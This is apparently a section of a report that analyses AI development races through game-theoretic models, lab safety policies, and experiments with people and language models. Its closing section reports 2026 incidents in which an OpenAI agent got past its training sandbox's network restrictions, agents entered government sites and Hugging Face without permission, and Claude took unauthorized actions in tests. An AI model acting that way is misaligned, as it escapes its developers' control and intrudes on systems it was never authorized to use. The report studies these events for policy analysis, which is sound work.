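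Companies also prepare for much smaller disasters. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" covers any event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an event might not destroy the company that caused it, let alone its competitors.

This changes the results of two models in opposite directions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, smaller disasters give companies less reason to stop. In the example used to introduce their stopping rule, another month of development permanently raised a company's profits by 2%, so the company continued as long as the chance of disaster that month was below 2%. If a disaster would cost it only a quarter of its future profits, it would continue until the chance reached 8%.

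In Tan's model, by contrast, limited disasters give developers less reason to deploy first. The loss from a disaster cancels out of the decision only if it is the same for the leader and the follower. The developer responsible for a limited disaster would probably face more lawsuits and lose more customers than its rival would, so deploying first would carry an extra cost.

### How large is the risk?

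Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of disaster from AI at 10% or more. Altman has said only that it is not zero, and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible.

Even the higher estimates may be too low to restrain a company that cares only about profits. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, and a 25% chance is about 3% a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of pacing, if a period lasts ten years, neither company wants to pace unless the hazard is at least 5% a year, or 39% over a decade. If the whole 10% chance fell within two years, the hazard would be about 5% a year, but it would have to stay that high to make pacing worthwhile.

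The result changes if developers count more than their own profits. In the first table of this kind, a lone racer could earn 15, a joint stop was worth 10 to each developer, and a disaster left both with nothing. The game became a coordination problem when the chance of disaster reached one in three. We calculate that this threshold would fall to 10% if each developer counted a disaster as a loss of 35, and to 1% if each counted it as a loss of 485. Two executives who agree that the risk is 10% could therefore be playing different games if they differ on how large a loss a disaster would be.

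Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far careful development can reduce the risk. Amodei thinks the risks can be very small "with the right choices", and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Lifland's group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. The group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

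If Lifland is right, the slowdown would probably have to last longer than profit-seeking companies would accept. In the pacing example, again with a ten-year period, two level companies facing a 9% hazard would wait no more than 15 months for safety to catch up. Up to a point, a higher hazard would make them wait longer, but we calculate that no constant hazard would make them wait more than about 3.4 years, because at very high hazards they wouldn't expect to survive the wait.

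If Amodei is right that safeguards can make a given level of capability much less dangerous, companies may respond by building more capable systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's contest for market share, two companies that raced to the ceiling had a 78% chance of disaster. If better safeguards halved the hazard at every level of capability, the ceiling would rise from 3.47 to 5.20, and if the companies still raced to it, the chance of disaster would be 83%. The disaster would come later on average, and the companies would earn more in the meantime.

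That calculation doesn't refute Amodei's argument, since he wants companies to slow down as well as take more care. His view fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model better, because companies in that model face no danger as long as they stay within what safety research can handle. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but thinks Amodei asserts without argument that the same approach will work for more powerful ones.

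Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics, who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. If so, the executives' support for a slowdown is weaker evidence that they fear a disaster, and the models may exaggerate their willingness to stop. A low risk would also remove most of the case for slowing down, but only if it were low for society as well as for the companies. In the pacing example, both companies could prefer to race even when that meant a one-in-three chance of disaster within a decade.

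### Can rivals see each other's progress?

AI companies know their own capabilities but often have to guess at their rivals'. Fudenberg and Koh point to the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they have deployed, citing a 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which of its commitments about competitors apply. If the leading companies are a few months apart and each can keep a model to itself for several months, their public releases don't reveal who is ahead.

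Some information does come out early. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, disclosed that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Rivals learned from this that OpenAI had made a major advance. But the disclosure concerned only one kind of ability, and OpenAI chose when to make it.

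Anthropic publishes risk reports that describe its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It removes sensitive details, such as how it trains the models. The reports could reveal a dangerous new capability fairly soon, but they would be less useful to a rival that wanted to know how fast the next model was improving.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the industry to set limits using perplexity as a common measure of progress, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A single number is convenient, but companies would have to test their models on the same text and report the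 results honestly. Perplexity would also miss some of the improvement that comes from later training, such as practice at solving problems.

This lack of visibility matches the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model where each developer knows only its own capability. In most of the model's examples, that case was no more dangerous than one where all capabilities are public, so secrecy may do no harm when each developer chooses once. Secrecy does much more harm in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where companies stop or pace themselves only because they expect their rivals to notice and respond.

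But racing in secret may be less tempting than their pacing model implies, because hidden AI models can be dangerous too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading companies have written their competitors' behavior into their safety rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another company develops or releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision. In May 2026, when OpenAI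 published a separate document on its legal obligations, it still described the framework as its foundation, but by August it was preparing a new version of the framework.

Whether the provision is harmless depends on how disasters happen. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing one, while OpenAI's has a 2% chance with full safeguards and an 8% chance with weaker ones. If the two systems can fail independently, weaker safeguards raise the total risk from about 12% to 17%, and OpenAI's own conditions should rule them out. If both systems would fail at the same hidden threshold, as in Polborn's model, the total risk is that of the less careful company, which is 10% whichever safeguards OpenAI uses. OpenAI would judge which case is closer to the truth, at a time when it had a commercial reason to prefer the second.

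Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy dropped that promise. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

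In the July version of the policy, Anthropic says that if one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's commitments now depend on the situation. The first two rows of the table below apply only to models powerful enough to replace Anthropic's whole research staff or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
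|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
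| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing if its own models needed it |

One reading is that both companies are racing and have changed their rules to allow it. Anthropic removed its promise because of competition, though it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen". The last row of the table, which matters most in a race, contains no commitment to delay. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. That could make any future promise less credible, and in Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, companies that trust each other too little race until disaster.

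The other reading is that restraint should depend on what rivals do. In a coordination problem, a developer does best by matching its rival. An unconditional promise of restraint can even encourage a rival to race, because it removes the threat of a response. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example with a hazard of 0.9, speeding up was worthwhile only if the rival never responded or responded too late.

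The second row of Anthropic's table fits this reading better than the first. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer wants to race even if all the others are careful, whereas Anthropic promises to match them in that case. OpenAI's provision offers less support, because it allows OpenAI to respond to less careful rivals but doesn't reward rivals for restraint.

Anthropic may rarely have to act on its promise, though, because the promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all four would provide it is 41%. Two companies with this policy could also keep racing while each waited for the other to prove that it was safe. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping example suggests a lower standard of proof. With an average detection lag of two years, a company in that example should stop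 first if it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that its rival is willing to follow.

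## Do people race when the models say they should?

Game theory predicts what players will do if they understand their payoffs and act on them, which real people may not do. Researchers have tested the predictions on volunteers playing for small sums, on language models, and on scientists whose careers depend on publishing first.

### An AI race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. About 340 finished the game. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected total of nine. The player who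 had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. An unsafe player earned 2.4 points against a safe rival, who earned 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 each, and two safe players earned 1 each. But a winner who had been unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

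The table shows the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas. The last column shows how often real players chose unsafe development from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by real players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
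| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

When the maximum is 10%, a player should be unsafe whatever its rival does, and both players prefer an unsafe race to a safe one. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching its rival, as in a coordination problem.

Players could also change course during the race, which makes restraint harder. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that round carries only about a 7% chance of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore modeled a population whose members imitate successful strategies, including strategies that copy the rival's last move. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues rebuilt this model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and found that players in its main version choose unsafe development 99%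 of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

Real players hardly responded to the danger. They were more careful than the model predicts at the two lower levels of risk and far more reckless at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the results did not support it. The 10% group did take more risks, but the researchers added that group later, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

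People responded much more to each other. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people unsafe, has weaker support. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of a player choosing unsafe development, but this result was barely significant. When the player had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the estimated association was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

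People probably copy rivals in other settings too, since they also do it in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But the rates of unsafe play are a poor guide to how developers would behave. The prize was only two pounds. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken alone. The setback also hurt only the winner, which made second place the safest position in the race, whereas in Tan's model the loser suffers the winner's disaster too.

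### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play this game in August 2026. In the main comparison, seven models each produced 60 sets of choices. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. Three Gemini models chose it more often, from 73% to 83% of the time, and the other four chose it less often: GPT-5-nano 17%, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%.

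The next table shows how unsafe play varied with the level of danger for the five models with published figures at each level. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the imitation model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
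| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every choice at 10% risk and in almost none at 90%. It was unsafe in 33% of its choices overall, so it was probably also safe most of the time at 60%. These choices make sense given the payoffs in the first table, where a pair that stays safe at the two higher levels of risk reaches the better of the two equilibria.

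Pham and colleagues also sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, whereas every Claude Opus 5 game they analyzed fell into two. They conclude that the models' strategies are more extreme and less varied than people's. The difference in variety is probably due in part to comparing 340 different people with one model run 60 times. A single person who played 60 races might look fairly uniform too.

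The AI models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive was very cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a test of attitudes to risk before the race barely predicted how they played.

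It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. A model that can't track the race may still produce moves that look strategic by accident.

Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't settle the theoretical dispute over whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs in each round changed with the number of players.

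A larger study found similar disagreement among models. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 dilemmas in which each side chooses once. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. The average was 47%.

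Average cooperation rose to 57% in "stag hunts", coordination problems whose payoffs rank in the same order as in the earlier table with a 40% chance of disaster. Cooperation should be easier in these games, yet five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, cooperated less often than in prisoner's dilemmas. Their choices seem to reflect something besides the payoffs, perhaps how each story sounded.

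None of this shows how the people who run AI companies would behave. It matters more if they ask AI systems for strategic advice or let them make decisions, because the outcome could then depend on which model they use and how they describe themselves to it.

### Acting before a rival

Economists have been testing preemption games for longer. In these games, players benefit from acting first. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) reports that competition made people invest much earlier than they did alone. The 2008 working version describes an experiment with 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who earned about $20 on average.

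Each student watched the value of an investment move up and down on a screen. It began at 50 and tended to rise, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment. Investing cost each student between 50 and 80, an amount only that student knew. In some rounds a student was alone and could wait for a high value. In others, three students competed, and the first to invest received the value minus their cost, and the other two got nothing.

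Students playing alone typically invested when the value reached about 80 in one version of the game and 87 in another. With two rivals, they invested at about 66 or 67 in both. The theory predicts that competition will make students invest at lower values and that the difference between the two versions will disappear. It also predicts that the student with the lowest cost will invest first, which happened in about 80% of the competitive rounds.

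Experience made the students hurry more, which the theory doesn't predict. At the start of the competitive rounds, they waited for a profit of 7 or 8 points. By the end of the 25 rounds, they accepted about 3 or 4, according to our calculation from Anderson and colleagues' estimates. If developers learn in the same way, a race might speed up even if the prize and the number of rivals stay the same.

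The experiment supports the older idea that competition destroys the value of waiting. It doesn't test Tan's more alarming claim that rivals will deploy a technology even at an expected loss. The software did not let students invest when the value was below their cost, so the worst result of hurrying was a smaller profit.

People also seem to behave much as theory predicts in wars of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give up. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran about 3,800 such contests over which company would leave an overcrowded market, and the players left at close to the predicted times. In that game, though, waiting costs money and can't cause a disaster that ends the game for both sides.

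### Stopping short of a threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany faced a shared disaster in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips for €0.10 each and another 10 for €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

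Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips, or 15 per person. A fair share cost €6. If the other nine students bought theirs, a student who bought none would save €6 but lose about €15 in the resulting disaster, so contributing was better. Of these 20 groups, 18 avoided the disaster. In each of the other two, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. We calculate that this was worth €0.20 to the buyer, including the €0.05 payment, and €2 to the whole group. Buying a chip at €1 therefore benefited the group but lost the buyer money, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. On average, students pledged nearly 16 chips each but bought about 8, and disaster struck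 all 20 groups.

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not cause the same harm. Ten of the groups that knew the threshold were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided the disaster.

These results are discouraging for AI, because nobody knows what level of capability would bring disaster. If developers behaved like the students, they would need to know roughly where the danger begins, as well as agree that a disaster would be terrible, to stop in time.

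That knowledge might not have to be exact. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed to cooperate when it was wide, with a sharp change between the two. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

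AI developers may face a harder problem than the Magdeburg students, who knew the odds, because experts disagree widely about how likely an AI disaster is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty was most harmful when players did not know how likely each threshold was. Groups in the study did better when members signaled early that they were willing to contribute.

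The students made their purchases at the same time, so they couldn't respond if someone broke a pledge, whereas developers might be able to. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, companies can stop in time without knowing where the threshold is, because each can see what the other does and react. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment is therefore better evidence about unenforced pledges than about restraint that rivals can monitor. The stakes were also low, because each student had a separate €20 to cover any losses and couldn't lose their own money.

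### Scientists racing to publish

The best evidence from outside laboratory experiments concerns structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the data can resolve.

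In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 of these structures. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each result, using facts known before the project began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many earlier papers had been written about the protein. They then compared promising projects, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

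The promising projects were over 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Projects typically took 1.8 years, and scientists finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner. The results were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is like dropping from the middle of the field to about the 24th percentile if quality follows a bell curve.

When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of each protein, in case important proteins were harder to study, the difference in quality shrank by only about 10%. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to worry about coming first.

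Quality was lower on promising projects in these groups too, but by much less. From Hill and Stein's estimates, we calculate a drop of about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for other scientists. If difficulty and other hidden factors affect these groups and other scientists equally, competition explains the remaining 0.39, or about 60% of the drop among other scientists.

A survey experiment supports this explanation. Hill and Stein surveyed researchers in several fields and randomly varied how much competition they thought a project faced. Those who expected more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

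The biologists cut corners even though losing did them fairly little harm. An earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention. A race can therefore reduce quality even without an all-or-nothing prize. This makes the result relevant to AI companies, which so far have also been able to come second and stay in business.

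But other scientists can correct a poor protein structure. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The biologists who hurried also did not risk their own survival. Developers who believed their haste could ruin them might be more careful, but this fear would do little to prevent smaller failures that mainly hurt other people.

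## What does one developer's restraint achieve?

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares a race among three AI companies with a common rule that slows all three equally. The race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in disaster. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of disaster is about 6%. If only one company slows down that much, the chance is still 57%. These figures come from a scenario based on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured the most important inputs.

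### What a month of delay is worth

The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It always uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

A slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by almost two thirds. But a slower company is also exposed for longer to the danger of the models it already has. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge has the larger effect. When the companies race, each uses half of its computing power for capability. If all three then took a month longer, the total hazard over the period would fall by about 0.083, which lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to about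 73%.

A company that delays alone achieves only a third of that reduction, because its rivals' models are as dangerous as before. Suppose that each company will be worth 100 if there is no disaster, and that one of them will also win a prize of 300. Three evenly matched companies then expect 200 each. If one arrives a month late, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3% to 31.7%. That costs it about 5, or 2.5% of what it expects, and waiting another month for its money costs 0.25%. The delay raises its chance of surviving by about 2.75% in relative terms, which only just matches the combined loss, so the company has no reason to slow down.

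A common rule doesn't change any company's chance of winning, so each company loses only 0.25% from a month's delay, which initially removes the full 0.083 of hazard. The companies would therefore agree to keep slowing until another month removed only 0.0025, which happens when each uses 0.06% of its computing power on capability. They would still finish in 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, giving them about 2,900 times as much by the end as at the start. That assumption seems doubtful, since companies that had almost stopped improving their models might buy far fewer chips.

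### Two forces that strengthen each other

The companies race because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only its own loss from a disaster it might cause, even though that disaster would ruin all three. Economists call the harm to the other two companies an externality.

Gan removes each force separately to see how much difference it makes. We calculated the 37 months in the table from his formula.

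| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, each counts only its own loss (the race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, each counts everyone's losses | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, each counts only its own loss | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No contest, each counts everyone's losses (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

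Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

The order matters because each force makes the other stronger. A company that counts only its own loss requires three times as large a cut in hazard before it will accept another month of delay. This raises the required cut from 0.25% to 0.75% without the contest, and from 2.75% to 8.25% with it. The share of the danger that comes from the contest therefore has no single value. Removing either force alone would still help a great deal.

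Gan also describes an arrangement that would remove both forces without limiting anyone's speed. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work at the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would affect everyone's danger and everyone's arrival date in the same proportion. Each company would then weigh delay against danger as the whole industry would, and would slow to the pace of the common rule.

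This result holds only if companies publish all their findings immediately. A company that published late, or kept its best findings private, would regain a head start, so somebody would have to enforce the arrangement. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too. The danger in Gan's model is AI that its developers fail to control, so open publication looks less attractive to anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

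### How much depends on judgment

Gan took four inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group: the three companies, the 18 months, the 75% chance of disaster, and a judgment that government limits on each company's risk would reduce that chance to 40%. Gan assumed most of the other inputs, including the racing speed. Gan chose the figure of half for the share of computing power that companies spend on capability, then worked out how strong the contest would have to be to produce it, so the figure isn't a prediction of the model.

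A one-year head start must multiply a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The race would take 29 months, with a 49% chance of disaster, if the contest were half as decisive, and 15 months, with an 81% chance, if it were twice as decisive.

Gan repeated the analysis with a 25% chance of disaster, another forecasting group's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI this century. The common rule then reduces the chance to 3.8%. Removing the contest first achieves 69% of that reduction, and removing it second achieves 20%, for an average of 44%. In this case, making each company count everyone's losses would do more than abolishing the prize.

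The calibration fails if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12%. No contest of any strength then produces the assumed racing speed, because the companies would go faster than that even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed race, so their figures should be lower than the model's, but a reader who shares the researchers' view has reason to be wary of blaming the contest for the race.

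The calibration also fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous. A company whose rivals spend half of their computing power on capability would do better either to stop almost completely or to go as fast as possible. If Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest fixed, companies facing a period of 9 or 12 months choose to go as fast as possible, and the chance of disaster is 77% to 79%. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so a period this short is plausible.

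More safety work reduces the risk less while companies are racing than it would under a common rule. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the companies would take more computing power from their customers and raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of disaster would fall only to 54%, compared with 4.1% if the companies did the same amount of safety work under a common rule.

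### When only one company slows down

If one company cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06% and the other two are free to choose, they cut theirs too, but only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls to 57%, about a quarter of the way from its level in the race to its level under the common rule. Most of the improvement comes from the restrained company's own models. We calculate that the chance would have been 61% if the rivals had not reacted.

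The rivals slow down because each now has about an even chance of winning the prize and slightly less to gain from another month's lead. But Gan finds that if the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to one developer's slight slowdown by speeding up.

A company that slows down alone mostly benefits its competitors. We also calculated the companies' expected payoffs, using the same values of 100 for each company and 300 for the prize and allowing for disaster and delay. If all three race, each expects about 48. If one holds back, it expects 38 and each of its rivals expects 102. Under a common rule, each would expect nearly 160.

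The company would lose much less with milder restraint. If it reduced its capability research to 10% of its computing power, it would arrive about ten months later and lose about 2% of its expected payoff. The chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 68%.

These modest benefits depend on the assumption that each company's AI models add their own danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the hazard depends only on the frontier, so if two companies are level, one can slow down without making anyone safer. Even a supporter of Anthropic's revised safety policy, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, did not think that either the old or the new version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

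### The pauses of 2026

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to find information got past the network restrictions around its training environment and reached a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, as it recounted in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more safeguards. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services ran as usual.

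OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorized behavior.

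Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for the delay it announced on November 30, which moved the start of training for a more powerful generation of models from November to January. It wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment first. In the passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also transferred more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

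Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because its other research continued. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. We calculate from Gan's model that postponing dangerous AI by three days would lower a 75% chance of disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and that six weeks would lower it by about one point. Neither figure includes the benefit of the extra safety work, which was the purpose of the delay.

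Another of Anthropic's measures may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. Lifland's group estimates that applying this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Longer waits also have limited effects, because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

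Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company has given up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a company that claimed to pause but kept racing.

There is little sign that either OpenAI or Anthropic slowed down because the other had. OpenAI first paused some of its training on August 18, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it too had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)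 attributes the suspension to Anthropic's own incidents in security tests. Because Anthropic had not announced the suspension while it was happening, its example could hardly have encouraged OpenAI to pause.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. When Anthropic announced its delay, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same. We know of no other developer that matched the delay in the following days, but rivals had very little time to respond.

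These cases are a poor test of whether restraint spreads, because both companies had similar accidents in the same summer, which would explain similar pauses even if neither paid any attention to the other. They do show that a company will accept a short delay while its rivals carry on. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But pausing can also benefit the company in ways that Gan's model leaves out. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused in August.

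### Should the laggard pause first?

Some people who worry about AI argue that the developer in second place should pause before the leader does. A laggard that can't win gives up very little by pausing. The leader then no longer has to fear being overtaken, so it can slow down and take more care.

Armstrong and colleagues' model strongly supports this, because the leader takes more care when it is further ahead. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5, if the laggard paused and so widened the lead from 0.1 to 0.4, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 20%. We calculate that the pause would also raise the laggard's own expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.4. If the leader instead paused until the two were level, disaster would be almost certain. But a laggard with an enmity of 1 gains nothing from a rival's success, so it would have no reason to pause.

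The argument fails in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model because the leader would race for profit, not out of fear. At a hazard of 0.9, only the threat that the laggard will resume racing keeps the leader from doing so. If the laggard paused for good, we calculate that racing would be worth 0.53 to the leader and pacing 0.50, so the leader would race. A laggard's pause would therefore help only if the laggard remained ready to start again.

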